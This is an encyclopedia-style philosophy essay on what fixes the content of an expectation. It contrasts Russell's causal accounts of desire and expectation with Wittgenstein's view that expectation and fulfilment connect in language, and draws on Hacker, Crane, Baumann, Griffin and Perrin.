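# What fixes the content of an expectation: its role in language or what would fulfil it in the world

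## Expectations, what they are about, and what fulfils them

An expectation is a belief about what will happen, and later events can fulfil or disappoint it. Philosophers treat expectation as a case of intentionality, the way beliefs, wishes, fears and orders are about something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the general question with a thought about a sheep. What makes the thought about that sheep and not something else? Perhaps it resembles the sheep, or perhaps it originated in an encounter with the sheep. The question is harder for expectations because the expected event has not happened and may never happen. Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein gave opposed answers in the first half of the twentieth century, and current theories still divide in roughly the same way.

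A short example in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) brings out most of the difficulty. A man sees someone aim a gun and says "I expect a bang", and the shot goes off. The bang was not literally in his expectation already, since no bang had occurred in his mind. But Wittgenstein also denies that the noise merely accompanied the fulfilment, as a second guest might arrive with the one the host was expecting. The noise itself fulfilled the man's expectation, because without it he would not have got what he expected.

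### Content, object and fulfilment

Suppose a man expects that there will be a bang. The content of his expectation is what he expects, as he conceives of it. English usually gives the content in a "that" clause, here "that there will be a bang". The object of his expectation is the actual event that fulfils it, however anyone describes that event.

An example from the philosopher Tim Crane's *Wittgenstein and Intentionality* shows how the content of an expectation differs from its object. Crane expects the postman to bring his mail in the morning. Unknown to him, there are two postmen, Mr Jones, who comes on Monday, and Mr Smith, who comes on Tuesday. His expectation has the same content on both days, but a different event fulfils it each day. Mr Smith is also the local parson, who delivers mail to supplement his income. Crane would be surprised to find the parson in his yard with a mailbag,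 and in one good sense he did not expect the parson. The parson's delivery still fulfils his expectation, because the content of an expectation covers only a few of an event's many properties.

An expectation's fulfilment condition is what has to happen for it to be met. Wishes and orders have fulfilment conditions too, and a belief's fulfilment condition is its truth condition. Crane (2001) points out in *Intentional objects* that several kinds of mental state can have the same content. If the bystander expects that there will be a bang, the marksman wants there to be one, and a second bystander merely believes that one is coming, the same event would fulfil all three states.

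A short report of an expectation can leave out part of what would fulfil it. Suppose the gun jams just as a car backfires in the next street. The man said only "a bang", but he had in mind a bang from that gun, so most people would say that he did not get what he expected. Peter Baumann makes the same point about desires in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*. Mary may want her friends' quarrel to end without wanting to end it by shooting them. So the "that" clause is a good guide to content but does not always state it in full.

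Fulfilment differs from satisfaction, the relief or quiet that ends a want, though the two are easily confused. Someone who wants an apple may eat a pear and lose the craving. The pear has satisfied him, but his wish for an apple is unfulfilled. Baumann quotes this example from Wittgenstein and adds another to show that fulfilment and satisfaction can each occur without the other. Annie wants a ham sandwich. If she eats one and is still hungry, her want has been fulfilled but she isn't satisfied. She might instead eat a cheese sandwich and be content, even though she didn't get what she wanted. Philosophers have no settled usage for these terms. Wittgenstein uses one word for both, and remarks that he might not have been satisfied if his wish had been satisfied.

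Similarly, an expectation can give way to relief without being fulfilled. The man watching the gun braces himself. If a friend tells him that it is a stage prop, he relaxes, though nothing has fulfilled his expectation. This distinction matters because one might define what a person wants as whatever brings relief, roughly as Russell did.

### The absent event

Suppose again that the gun jams, this time with no car nearby. Until the marksman pulls the trigger, this case may be exactly like the one in which the gun fires. He sees the same thing, says the same words and expects a bang in both. But when the gun jams, there is no bang, then or later, for his expectation to be related to, so something else must give the expectation its content. Presumably the same thing also does so when the gun fires.

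An ordinary relation holds only between things that exist. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein points out that one can look for a man who is not there, but one cannot hang him. Because "expect" and "look for" take a grammatical object just as "hang" does, expecting can also seem to connect a person with some existing thing. The puzzle is what sort of relation a mind can have to something that does not exist. Wittgenstein expresses it in the deliberately odd remark that a wish "seems already to know" what would satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same puzzle in the work of Franz Brentano, who brought intentionality into modern philosophical discussion in the late nineteenth century.

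In *Intentional objects*, Crane raises a problem for John Searle's view that what a mental state is about is just an ordinary thing. On Searle's view, when Bill admires President Carter, he admires the man himself, not some intermediary. That seems right about Carter, but people also think about things that do not exist. Ponce de León looked for the Fountain of Youth, and if the atheist is right, the theist has spent his life thinking about something unreal. If everything that mental states are about is an ordinary existing thing, and some of those things do not exist, it follows that some ordinary existing things do not exist.

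One solution is to accept a special class of non-existent things that thoughts can be about, but nobody can say what these things are like. Crane borrows an observation from Elizabeth Anscombe, Wittgenstein's pupil and translator: she can think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, but she cannot hit a man of no particular height. Similarly, the man watching the gun may expect a bang without expecting any exact loudness, though every bang that occurs has an exact loudness. There seems to be no good answer to how loud a non-existent bang would be, and this is a reason to think that his expectation is not about such a thing.

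Crane thinks both replies wrongly assume that "object of thought" names a kind of thing. He compares the phrase with "object of attention". Nobody speaks of a "thing of attention", because to be an object in this sense is only to be attended to. His "intentional objects" therefore include some that do not exist. If "object" instead means the actual event that fulfils an expectation, then an expectation always has a content but has an object only if things turn out as the person expected.

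This removes the contradiction but does not explain how the expectation gets its content. The puzzle rules out a relation to the particular bang as the source of that content, because that bang has not happened. The content could still depend on bangs the man has heard before, his command of the word "bang", or other speakers' use of it, since all of these are in place when he speaks.

### Two families of answer

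The dispute has long centred on the distinction between internal and external relations. A relation between two things is internal if they could not lack it and remain what they are, and external if they could. Wittgenstein's early example of an internal relation, which Crane quotes, is one shade of blue being brighter than another. It is unthinkable that those two shades should not stand in that relation. A gun's relation to the table it lies on is external, because the same gun could lie on a different table. Causal relations are usually external as well. This older sense of "internal" is the one that matters for expectations, but Crane notes that metaphysicians now often use the word for something weaker, a relation that follows from the intrinsic features of the things related. In that sense a man's being taller than his brother is internal, although either could have grown to another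 height.

Inferentialism is the view that a sentence gets its content from its inferential role within a linguistic practice, which is what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. "There will be a bang" follows, given some background, from "he is about to fire a loaded gun". It implies "there will be a noise" and rules out "there will be silence". Speakers hold one another to these connections by keeping track of what each is committed to and entitled to say, which is called scorekeeping. Observation reports connect the practice to the world. They are statements that people make in response to what they perceive and do not infer from other statements. When the man who said "There will be a bang" hears the shot, he says "That was a bang", and speakers treat this as confirming his earlier statement. On this view, the earlier statement needs no relation to a future event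 to have its content, and inferentialists hope to explain reference itself in similar terms. The obvious worry is whether connections among sentences, even together with observation reports, are enough to relate the sentences to actual bangs.

On a referential account, by contrast, content depends on a relation between a word or mental state and things in the world. The relation may be causal, so that a state concerns bangs because bangs have regularly caused it. It may instead lie in a word's history, or in a function, such as preparing a creature for loud noises. These relations are external because the same sound or brain state could have had a different history. Such accounts apply easily to a dog that has never learned a language, but they have persistent trouble explaining error. A slammed door may produce the same state in the man as a gunshot does, and defenders of these accounts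 have to explain why the state represents only gunshots and not slammed doors as well.

Baumann presents the quarrel between Russell and Wittgenstein as one about whether the link between a desire and its content is external and contingent or internal and conceptual. That is accurate as history, but it can hide how much referential and inferentialist theorists can agree on. Both can accept that only a bang would fulfil an expectation of a bang, so described. They disagree about why the man's state counts as an expectation of a bang in the first place. A referential theorist can say that it does so because of an external relation to past bangs, and that the fulfilment condition then follows. So the internal link is real, but it does not by itself favour inferentialism.

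Writers often place Wittgenstein among the inferentialists, but the label fits him only loosely. He writes that expectation and fulfilment "make contact" in language. But he thought that philosophical problems come from confusion about how words work, and that the cure is to lay out what speakers already know. He called this a grammatical investigation, using "grammar" to cover much more than syntax. Crane illustrates this with the remark that one plays patience by oneself. Someone who denies it has broken no rule of syntax but has not grasped what patience is. An inferentialist theory is meant to explain, whereas *Philosophical Investigations* states that grammar describes the use of signs and in no way explains it.

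The usage that Wittgenstein describes is also wider than inference. It includes walking up and down and looking at the clock while waiting for someone, and teaching a word by pointing at a thing. Robert Brandom, whose inferentialism is the most fully developed, acknowledges this difference. In *Some Strands of Wittgenstein's Normative Pragmatism* (2019), he asks what could justify another theory of meaning after Wittgenstein's warnings against having one. He traces those warnings in part to the view that philosophers create their own problems by postulating entities such as "meanings". An objection to Wittgenstein's reminders therefore does not necessarily apply to Brandom, and Wittgenstein could still have been wrong to do without a theory even if Brandom's succeeds.

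### Expecting rain and saying so

"It will rain" is about the weather, while "I expect rain" is also about the speaker. A dry day makes the first statement false but not the second, since the speaker may really have expected rain. Someone who says "I expect rain" while sure of sunshine has misdescribed himself even if it rains. In conversation the two statements often serve the same purpose. People say "I expect" to soften a forecast, and someone who answers "No, the front has moved north" is disputing the forecast, not the speaker's state of mind.

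A self-report is a statement by a speaker or system about its own belief or other state. One way to make a self-report is by introspection, in which the speaker forms the report on the basis of the state reported. A man who notices that he has packed an umbrella and concludes that he must be expecting rain has made a self-report without introspecting, because he has reasoned from his own behaviour as a stranger might. Wittgenstein was suspicious of any account on which people look inward and perceive their expectations. He thought it distorted the words to say that an expectant man perceives his expectation, rather than that he expects. On his view "I expect a bang" expresses the expectation, much as bracing oneself does, and anyone who hears it learns what the man expects. Even so, people do lie about what they expect, and sometimes they are wrong about it. Whether checking what they say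 means comparing it with their conduct or with the state itself depends partly on what gives the state its content.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce sentences of both kinds. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe them as artificial neural networks, layers of simple connected units with a numerical weight on each connection. Developers first train the network on a large body of text, often trillions of words. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. After "To be or not to", for instance, a trained network may give the highest probability to "be". The network produces text by predicting a token, adding it to the sequence and repeating. At this stage it continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.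 Developers therefore train it further, first on sample prompts with suitable responses and then on responses that people have ranked, to favour output that is helpful, honest and harmless. This training can also shape what a model outputs about itself. The first stage rewards predicting tokens, but Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from this that the finished system does nothing else. The training objective helps explain why the weights have the values they do, but researchers have to study the trained system to find out what the network does with them.

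## Russell's account: fulfilment as a causal relation

For years Russell agreed with Brentano that mental states are essentially about objects. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he gave up that view and tried to explain what desires and expectations are about through their causes and effects. He gave a different account of each. Critics often conflate the two accounts, although the best-known objection works much better against his account of desire than his account of expectation.

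### Desire as a push

Russell thought the common view of desire was the wrong way round. Most people would say that "I hope it will rain" and "I expect it will rain" express two attitudes to the same imagined rain. On that view, a desire begins with the thought of something absent, and the thought causes both the discomfort of lacking it and the effort to get it. Russell admitted that logic alone could not refute this view, and relied instead on evidence from psychoanalysis and animals.

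Psychoanalysts described patients who said they wanted one thing while acting in ways likely to bring about another. In Russell's own example, people have an impulse to hurt those they hate, so they come to believe that these people are wicked and that punishment will reform them. They can then inflict pain while thinking they only want to lead sinners to repentance. In such cases Russell trusted the outside observer over the patient.

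Russell concluded from animal behaviour that basic desire seems to be "a push, not a pull". Behaviour is all we can observe in animals. A hungry animal is restless, goes where it can often find food, eats, and perhaps falls asleep. Russell saw no need to add a thought of food that nobody could observe. He also found it impossible to believe that a bird building its first nest foresees the young it will raise there. He thought each step must come from an impulse the bird has at the time.

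Russell defined a behaviour-cycle as a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts it. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally by bringing a period of quiet, and the animal desires that result while the cycle lasts. By "accident" he meant that purely physical laws take over, as when an animal falls off a cliff. It struggles until it reaches the ground and then lies still, but nobody thinks it wanted to hit the ground.

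Discomfort starts the cycle, and Russell defined discomfort causally too. A sensation is uncomfortable if it prompts movements that tend to end it, and pleasant if it prompts no movement or only movements that prolong it. People, unlike birds, often have beliefs about what they want. Russell called a desire conscious when the person has a true belief about what will bring quiet. But the belief may be false, since only experience shows what ends a discomfort. Russell imagined a man whose lover has jilted him. The man wants revenge but is too proud to admit it, and decides that he wants to travel round the world. Believing this gives him a real, secondary desire to travel, so he goes. He finds the East disappointing until he hears that his former lover has been jilted too.

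### Expectation and the feeling of expectedness

Russell treated expectation as a kind of belief with its own characteristic feeling. Someone who has just seen lightning and is waiting for the thunder has this feeling, but someone who merely infers that there will be thunder next week does not.

Suppose a man goes to the station believing that a train will be there at a certain time. He finds the train, gets in, and it leaves when he expected. He first has images accompanied by belief, and then sensations. Russell says the sensation verifies the expectation when it is what the image "means". In memory, the sensation comes first and the image later.

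But it is unclear how the man could know that the sensation resembles the image. To compare them he would need both at once, and the image may have gone by the time the train arrives. Even if he still has an image, he cannot be sure that it is the earlier one unchanged. Russell saw little hope of solving this problem and turned to what he called "a more external and causal view". On this view, an event verifies the man's expectation if it gives him a feeling of expectedness linked to his memory of having expected it, so he need not compare anything. If the expectation also led him to act appropriately, such as by being at the station on time, that is further verification, but it is not essential.

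Russell's other example is looking up a familiar quotation and finding the expected words in the expected part of the book. He adds that the reader can strengthen the verification by writing the words down beforehand. This helps because the reader then has both sets of words in front of him, which brings back the comparison that Russell had just given up.

Russell thought that all verification ultimately consists in the fulfilment of expectations, even for beliefs about the past. To convince someone who doubts that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, a historian can only produce manuscripts and inscriptions, and the doubter then finds in them what the historian led him to expect.

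Russell explains the truth of an expectation in two ways, which can give different results. He first says that the whole experience, including the feeling of expectedness, may be defined as "constituting the truth of the expectation". A few pages later he explains truth without mentioning feelings: "Socrates precedes Plato" is true if the man Socrates really does stand in the relation of preceding to the man Plato. Suppose a reader expects the word "sullen", the book has "solemn", and he reads too carelessly to be surprised. He has the feeling of expectedness, but his expectation was false. The second explanation gives the right answer here, and it lets the meanings of the words or images determine in advance what would make the expectation true. Nothing in Russell's account of desire determines in advance what the animal wants, because that depends on what ends the cycle.

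### The punch and the third event

Wittgenstein criticised both accounts in *Philosophical Remarks*, a typescript of 1930. In his example, a man wants an apple, but someone punches him in the stomach and he loses his appetite. Because the punch ended his desire, Russell's theory seems to imply that he originally wanted the punch. Baumann cites the *Investigations* for this example, but it comes from section 22 of the *Remarks*. *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* (Griffin, 2015) gives the correct page. In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated a few years later, Wittgenstein extended the point to expectation. If a tension counts as an expectation that B will come only because B's coming relieves it, then nobody knows what he expects until it has happened.

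In section 21 of the *Remarks*, Wittgenstein makes a more general objection to Russell. He thought that only two things are involved when a thought is true, the thought and the fact, whereas Russell needs a third event, recognition, to connect them. Benoist writes in *Fulfilment* that, for Wittgenstein, recognising that an event fulfils an expectation means seeing an internal relation between the two, and that one need only look at the expectation to see it. A feeling could occur without the expected event, so it cannot be what connects the expectation to the event.

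Perrin (2012), in *Le rôle sémantique de l'attente*, draws two consequences from this complaint. If a feeling has to show the man which event he was expecting, he must also recognise it as the right feeling, which would take another feeling, and so on without end. And if the feeling determines what he was expecting, a man waiting for Mr X might have it when Mr Y walks in, and would have to conclude that he had been waiting for Mr Y.

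The regress is the weaker of these points, because it arises only if the man uses the feeling as evidence, and Russell could say that the feeling simply occurs. The case of Mr Y is a real problem for defining the truth of an expectation by a feeling. Russell could answer that the man's earlier image was of Mr X. He would then have to drop the definition, but could keep the rest of his account. Benoist takes Russell to hold that people must wait for the event to learn what they were expecting. That reading fits the lecture on desire much better than the lecture on truth, where the image comes first. The punch example is therefore mainly an objection to Russell's account of desire.

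### Can Russell's account of desire survive the punch?

Baumann thinks that Russell can deal with the punch itself by distinguishing a want that is satisfied from one that merely stops, as when someone gives up on having spaghetti carbonara tonight. A want is satisfied only when the person gets relief or pleasure, and this must result from behaviour that the discomfort set off. The punch meets neither condition. The second condition also excludes lucky relief, as when a falling branch scratches a man's itchy elbow through nothing he did.

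But this repair does not separate satisfaction from fulfilment. Someone who looks for an apple and happily eats a pear has relieved his discomfort by his own efforts, so the repaired theory still implies that he wanted the pear.

Russell's definition also contains the word "tending", which suggests another repair. Looking for apples does not tend to end in a punch, so perhaps an animal wants whatever behaviour of that kind usually leads to. Griffin works this version out and rejects it. To discover how such behaviour usually ends, an observer has to collect cases of it, and the obvious cases are searches for apples. But Russell was relying on the tendency to show that they were searches for apples. It is often hard to choose the right class of cases for estimating a probability, but people can normally start with apple-seeking and then argue about, say, whether to include years of famine,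 whereas Russell cannot start with apple-seeking because he has yet to identify it.

Even with the right class of cases, Russell's theory would give the wrong results, because some people usually fail to get what they want. It would imply that a police force that rarely catches anyone wants criminals to escape, and that someone who keeps setting out to do 75 push-ups but stops exhausted at 50 wanted to do 50 all along. No search for the elixir of life has ever found it, so no selection of cases could show that the searchers wanted it. Griffin allows that the theory might at best work for stereotyped routines, such as a dog circling before it lies down.

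Russell's definition makes an exception for accidents, so he might reply that the punch was one. He would then need a way to pick out the movements that physical laws alone explain, since those laws govern every movement an animal makes. Griffin imagines that he is about to have a drink when the bottle slips from his fingers and smashes. His body and the bottle could have moved in just the same way if he had let go on purpose. People call it an accident because they assume that he wanted the drink. A bungee jumper falls as a dead body would, but does so intentionally.

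Baumann also finds a circle here. Whether an event is an accident depends on which behaviour-cycle it interrupts, but an observer must set accidents aside before identifying the behaviour-cycle. He grants that explaining ordinary concepts in terms of one another is often harmless, but these are largely technical terms that Russell introduced to explain desire.

The exception for new behaviour-cycles causes even more trouble. Someone goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none and eats an apple. Until the last moment he moves exactly as he would have if he had wanted an apple from the start. Anthony Kenny, whose 1963 critique Griffin discusses, called Russell's definition "wholly unusable" because of such interruptions. Kenny argued that an observer would have to identify the second cycle before the first, which leads to an infinite regress. Griffin thinks this requirement is too strong,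 since the observer only needs to know that a new cycle has begun, whatever its purpose. But the observer cannot tell from the man's movements at the fruit bowl that a new cycle has begun.

Russell's account included inner feelings as well as behaviour, so he could say that a new discomfort marks the start of a new cycle. But then lacking a banana would have to cause a noticeably different discomfort from lacking an apple, which Griffin finds incredible. Mental images could distinguish the two wants more easily, but an image can start a cycle that ends when its object appears, even if the person did not want that outcome. For example, an image of a policeman might set a man hiding in shadows and driving through red lights until an actual policeman appears, though he did not want the policeman to arrest him. Russell had also tried to explain desire without relying on an image of the thing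 desired.

These objections seem decisive against Russell's definition as a general account of desire. Baumann adds another, about inference. If Annie wants a ham sandwich and believes that the shop next door sells them, she has a reason to go there, because her desire and her belief are both about ham sandwiches. It is hard to see how they could give her that reason if the content of her desire were simply whatever would quiet her.

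### Russell's earlier argument against James

Russell had himself used much the same argument against William James in *Theory of Knowledge*, written in 1913. James held that for an idea of one's dog to be knowledge of the dog, it must be able to lead through a series of experiences to the sight of a "jumping, barking, hairy body". Russell imagined setting out for the next street in the hope of finding his dog, and falling on the way into a coal-cellar where the dog had also fallen. He would have found the dog without having known where it was. Griffin takes the lesson to be that James needed to distinguish intended from unintended results, but had no theory of desire with which to do so.

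The example becomes an objection to Russell's later theory if the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so the theory seems to imply that Russell wanted to fall into the cellar. Griffin asks why Russell did not notice this. The original argument was about knowledge rather than desire, but that probably does not explain the oversight, because Russell's 1918 prison notes discuss the two together. Griffin's best guess is that Russell thought the exceptions for death, accident and new behaviour-cycles protected his theory.

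### What can be kept

Baumann concedes to Wittgenstein that a desire's content is its fulfilment condition, but he thinks Russell was right to connect desire with satisfaction. "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me" sounds paradoxical if it means that the apple would not satisfy the speaker in any way. So a rational person who believes she wants an apple also believes that an apple would satisfy her, at least to some degree. Baumann considers a reluctant addict irrational if he believes both that he wants the drug and that taking it will, all things considered, leave him dissatisfied.

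This is plausible but modest. It links two of a person's beliefs about her own desire, but does not explain what makes it a desire for an apple. It also does not carry over to expectation, since someone can expect a bang without thinking that it would be satisfying. The nearest parallel is that someone who believes she expects a bang should also believe that a bang would not surprise her.

Surprise is central to Perrin's defence of Russell, which distinguishes two kinds of expectation. French separates waiting for a friend in a café (*attendre*) from expecting that the postman will come at eight (*s'attendre à ce que*), while English "expect" and German *erwarten* can cover both. The first is conscious and concerns a particular person. The second is a belief about how things will go, which people seldom notice they have. A traveller expects that his train will not arrive by air, though he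 has probably never thought about it. Perrin argues that Wittgenstein was thinking of waiting, while Russell usually meant the belief. In one of Russell's examples, someone drinks from a glass expecting beer and gets tea, and only the shock makes him aware of what he expected. On this reading, the feeling of expectedness is just the absence of surprise, so there is no third event.

This is a useful correction, though Perrin admits that the text is far from clear. Russell does mention a feeling and an image, and an unnoticed expectation seems to involve neither. The absence of surprise is also too common to show that an expectation was true. A passenger absorbed in a newspaper may not notice that his train has left two minutes late.

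Perrin considers the reply that even an unnoticed belief must settle in advance what would make it true. He answers that this is a logical demand, and that stating it does not explain how a mind could meet it if the mind's successive moments are only causally connected. He is right, but Wittgenstein could agree and still be right about the logic. Perrin also points out that these beliefs are general, since people expect their legs to work without picturing any particular step. But a general belief like this has a definite content too, because it would be false if a leg failed to move.

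The most promising part of Perrin's defence is its causal account of what such beliefs are about. On this account, the traveller's expectation is about the train because it causes him to act in a way that suits the train's being there, an idea close to what philosophers now call success semantics. But being on the right platform at noon suits both catching the train and meeting a friend off it, so his behaviour up to then does not settle which he expects to do.

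## Wittgenstein's account: the link is made in language

Wittgenstein thought that an expectation already determines what would fulfil it, whether the man on the platform expects to catch the train or to meet a friend. He never gave up this view, but he first explained it with a metaphysical theory of how sentences depict the world, and later appealed only to ordinary rules for using words such as "expect".

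### Propositions as pictures

The metaphysical theory appears in Wittgenstein's first book, *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), and addresses a problem about false thoughts that goes back to Plato. In *Intentionality and the Harmony between Thought and Reality*, the Oxford philosopher Peter Hacker sets out the problem as three claims that all seem true. When a man thinks that it is raining and is right, what he thinks is what is the case. When he is wrong, what he thinks is not the case. He thinks the same thing both times. But if what he thinks when he is right is the fact itself, then when he is wrong there is no such fact, and he seems to be thinking nothing.

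Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, had avoided this by treating a thought as a separate object that people can think whether or not it is true. Hacker objects that, on Frege's account, people never think what is actually the case, even when they are right.

Wittgenstein proposed instead that a proposition is a picture of a possible state of affairs. The arrangement of notes in a musical score matches the arrangement of sounds in the music, though the score does not look like the music. He thought sentences likewise share a structure with what they depict, though only analysis reveals it. A fully analysed proposition would consist of simple names standing for simple, everlasting objects, and the names could combine in just the ways the objects can. "There will be a bang" would then depict the same possibility whether or not the gun goes off.

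Wittgenstein called this relation internal because the sentence could not be the proposition it is without depicting that possibility. Crane explains that the proposition must be related to a possible state of affairs, not an actual fact. If a proposition had to share its form with a fact, a false one would have no fact to share it with. It would then depict nothing and so would not be a proposition, which means that every proposition would be true.

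The theory required a world made of simple objects, of which Wittgenstein gave no examples, and it still needed something to connect names with those objects. His brief answer was that a speaker makes the connection by thinking the sense of the sentence, that is, by meaning the state of affairs it describes. But an act of meaning a bang needs explaining as much as the sentence "There will be a bang" does. Wittgenstein later rejected both the simple objects and these acts of meaning.

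### A rule for signs

Wittgenstein's new answer appears in remarks from the early 1930s that his executors published as *Philosophical Grammar* (1974). He puts the puzzle in terms of orders. Anyone who understands an order can tell what would count as obeying it, but how can they work out the action from the order before anyone has performed it?

On pages 161 and 162 Wittgenstein grants that a proposition determines in advance what will make it true, but he says this means only that the proposition p is the proposition that the fact p makes true. Similarly, he holds that "the wish that p" and "the wish satisfied by the event p" specify the same wish, where "satisfied" means fulfilled. Saying that the event p would fulfil the wish that p just states "a rule for signs", which allows a speaker to replace one phrase with the other.

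Hacker compares the two phrases with "the vixen" and "the female fox", which are two ways of referring to one animal. Nobody asks how being a female fox makes it a vixen. By contrast, when killing a married man makes his wife a widow, one can ask how the killing happened. A fact makes a thought true more in the way that being an unmarried man makes someone a bachelor.

In the rule, the description "that there will be a bang", which occurs in both phrases, picks out the expectation. So the rule takes us from one description of an expectation to another. We could not learn which expectation someone had by studying the event, because the same bang can fulfil one man's expectation of a bang and another man's expectation of a loud noise.

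### From the wish to the order

Wittgenstein reworked this material for sections 428 to 465 of *Philosophical Investigations*. Hacker, in *I should have liked to produce a good book*, considers them Wittgenstein's deepest criticism of the picture theory. He also thinks they are badly placed and so compressed that even very intelligent readers missed their target, since Wittgenstein hardly mentions it.

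In section 437, Wittgenstein asks how a wish can seem to know what would fulfil it when that thing does not exist. A natural reply, which he considers in the next two sections, is that a wish or expectation has a gap in it that only the right event will fit. A hollow cylinder is a complete piece of metal. We could call it "unsatisfied" and call the solid cylinder that fits inside it "its satisfaction", but it would lack something only because we had chosen to talk about it in that way.

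In sections 440 and 441, Wittgenstein says that "I should like an apple" does not mean that the speaker believes an apple will quell a feeling, which is roughly how Russell would have understood it. People are disposed, partly by nature and partly by training, to express their wishes spontaneously. When they do, Wittgenstein says, the question whether they know what they wish before they get it cannot arise.

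At the end of the gun example in section 442, someone says that the bang was not as loud as he had expected, and Wittgenstein asks whether there was a louder bang in his expectation. Benoist answers that there is only one bang, the real one, and that the expectation is a standard for measuring it, like a ruler. An expectation applies to what happens whether or not it is fulfilled, just as a ruler applies to a plank whether or not the plank is long enough. The mistake is to treat the standard as the same kind of thing as what it measures, as if a metre rule had to contain a plank one metre long.

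In section 443, Wittgenstein also notes that the word "red" occurs in both "Here is a red patch" and "Here there isn't a red patch", so it cannot indicate that something red is present. Likewise, the word "bang" in the report of an expectation does not show that there is a bang, mental or otherwise.

In section 444 a man is expecting a visitor. If the visitor comes, the door opens and someone walks in. Expecting him consists of walking up and down the room and looking at the clock now and then. These two sets of events are not at all alike, so it is puzzling that the same words, "he is coming", can describe both. But perhaps the man says as he paces, "I expect he'll come in." His remark contains the sentence that would describe the arrival, and the words have the same sense in both places. Someone explaining "he" or "coming" to a learner would give the same explanation for either use.

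Section 445 reads in full: "It is in language that an expectation and its fulfilment make contact." Section 444 makes this less mysterious. The expectation and the arrival share the sentence "he'll come in", which people use both to say what the man expects and to say what happened. The man's pacing does not resemble the arrival, and no process in his mind connects him to it in advance.

Section 458 does the same for orders. Although "An order orders its own execution" sounds as though the order had foreseen the deed, according to Wittgenstein it means only that if an order runs "Do such-and-such", then carrying it out is called "doing such-and-such". Someone who did not know this would be ignorant of how to use the word "order", not of a connection between two events. In section 460, a man brings a yellow flower and defends his choice by saying that this flower gave him a feeling of satisfaction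 after he heard the order. The obvious reply is that nobody asked him for the flower that would give him that feeling.

### Hacker's reading

On Hacker's reading, the relation between an expectation and its fulfilment is a relation between expressions, and it needs no link outside language. He still regards the relation as internal. Crane suggests that Wittgenstein largely stopped speaking of internal relations after the *Tractatus*, but Hacker counts about 180 later uses of the terminology in Wittgenstein's manuscripts. He thinks Wittgenstein kept the idea but changed his explanation of it. The *Tractatus* derived the internal relation from the structure of the world, while the later Wittgenstein treated it as the shadow of a rule that speakers follow.

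This reading also deals with the three claims about true and false thoughts. Suppose an officer orders Jack to climb the hill, and Jack obeys. Jack has done what the officer ordered, but he has not done the same as the officer ordered, because there are not two things to compare. Similarly, if a man thinks that it is raining and he is right, then "What did he think?" and "What was the case?" have the same answer. It doesn't follow that a single thing is both his thought and the fact, so when he is wrong, no such thing is missing.

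One objection is that language must be attached to the world somewhere, for example where a teacher points at something red and says "That is red." Hacker replies that the red object serves as a sample, and that samples, like words, belong to the means of representation. In his later paper he imagines a customer who ordered magenta silk and points at a colour chart to show that the silk he received is the wrong colour. The chart helps the customer say what he ordered. Hacker adds that he denies only that there is a pre-established harmony between language and the world, not that people refer to reality when they speak.

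Counting samples as part of language makes Wittgenstein's position less extreme than it sounds. But a red sample is still a red thing in the world. If speakers cannot explain "red" without red things, a referential theorist can reasonably say that the word's content depends on a relation to those things.

### The parson with the mailbag

Crane accepts the rule for signs but argues that there is more to say. In his example, Mr Smith the parson is also the Tuesday postman, though Crane does not know this. According to the rule, the expectation that the postman will bring the mail is the one that would be fulfilled if the postman brought it. But on Tuesday, Mr Smith's bringing the mail fulfils that expectation too.

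A neighbour might know that Crane is expecting the postman but not that the parson delivers mail. She would then not know that a visit from the parson with the mail would fulfil Crane's expectation. She would understand the word "expectation" but lack a fact about the town that no lesson in grammar, even in Wittgenstein's wide sense, could teach her. Since her ignorance would be about what fulfils the expectation, Crane concludes that there must be more to the relation between an expectation and its fulfilment than grammar.

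He thinks the point is general. For example, someone may judge that some of the world's best-value wines come from the South of France. Wines from Minervois or from Provence would make this judgement true, and in either case one can say what makes it true without repeating the judgement.

In Crane's own account, the content of his expectation represents a type of event, a delivery by the postman, and any event of that type can be its object. Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people must describe what someone is thinking of in a way that person would recognise. Crane agrees, so long as the aim is to report how the person conceives of it. But the restriction does not apply to the event that fulfils the expectation, since no event occurs "under a description".

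Wittgenstein may seem to have a reply. In section 465 of the *Investigations*, repeating a remark from *Philosophical Grammar*, he says that an expectation settles, for every possible event, whether that event would fulfil it. He makes an exception for expectations whose expression is indefinite, for instance because it contains a disjunction of possibilities. So perhaps Crane's expectation was indefinite, and amounted to expecting that Mr Jones or Mr Smith would come.

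Crane rejects this because he expected something perfectly definite, that the postman would bring his mail. Calling that indefinite sets a standard of definiteness unrelated to ordinary language, which was supposed to be Wittgenstein's subject. The list of names also fails to capture what Crane had in mind, because he did not know there were two postmen, and a delivery by a new recruit who took over the round on Wednesday would fulfil the expectation as well. Hacker, who disagrees with Crane about almost everything else, agrees that the passage is irrelevant here, since it concerns only disjunctive expectations.

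### The condition and the event

Hacker himself replies that Crane has changed the subject. Wittgenstein wanted to know how people can tell, from an expectation alone, what would fulfil it. If the expectation is that the postman will come, they can tell that his coming would fulfil it. They can't tell from the expectation alone that a visit from Mr Smith would fulfil it, so that case leaves nothing puzzling to explain.

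Hacker also shows that Wittgenstein had thought about such cases. In the *Big Typescript*, a long manuscript from 1933, a man responds to the order "Leave the room" by jumping out of the window. Wittgenstein says that a justification is possible here even though the description of the action differs from the order. The justification Hacker gives is that jumping out of the window is one way of leaving the room. The cases differ slightly, because anyone who understands the words can see that the man has left the room, while it takes local knowledge to see that the parson is the postman. But in both cases a further premise connects the action with the words.

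Crane criticizes Wittgenstein for holding that one can describe what fulfils an expectation only in the words that specify the expectation. In *Is Intentionality Real Enough?*, Paternoster (2016) questions whether Wittgenstein held this view and finds little evidence for it in the text. Wittgenstein does use the same words for both in his examples, but that may be only because it is most natural to do so.

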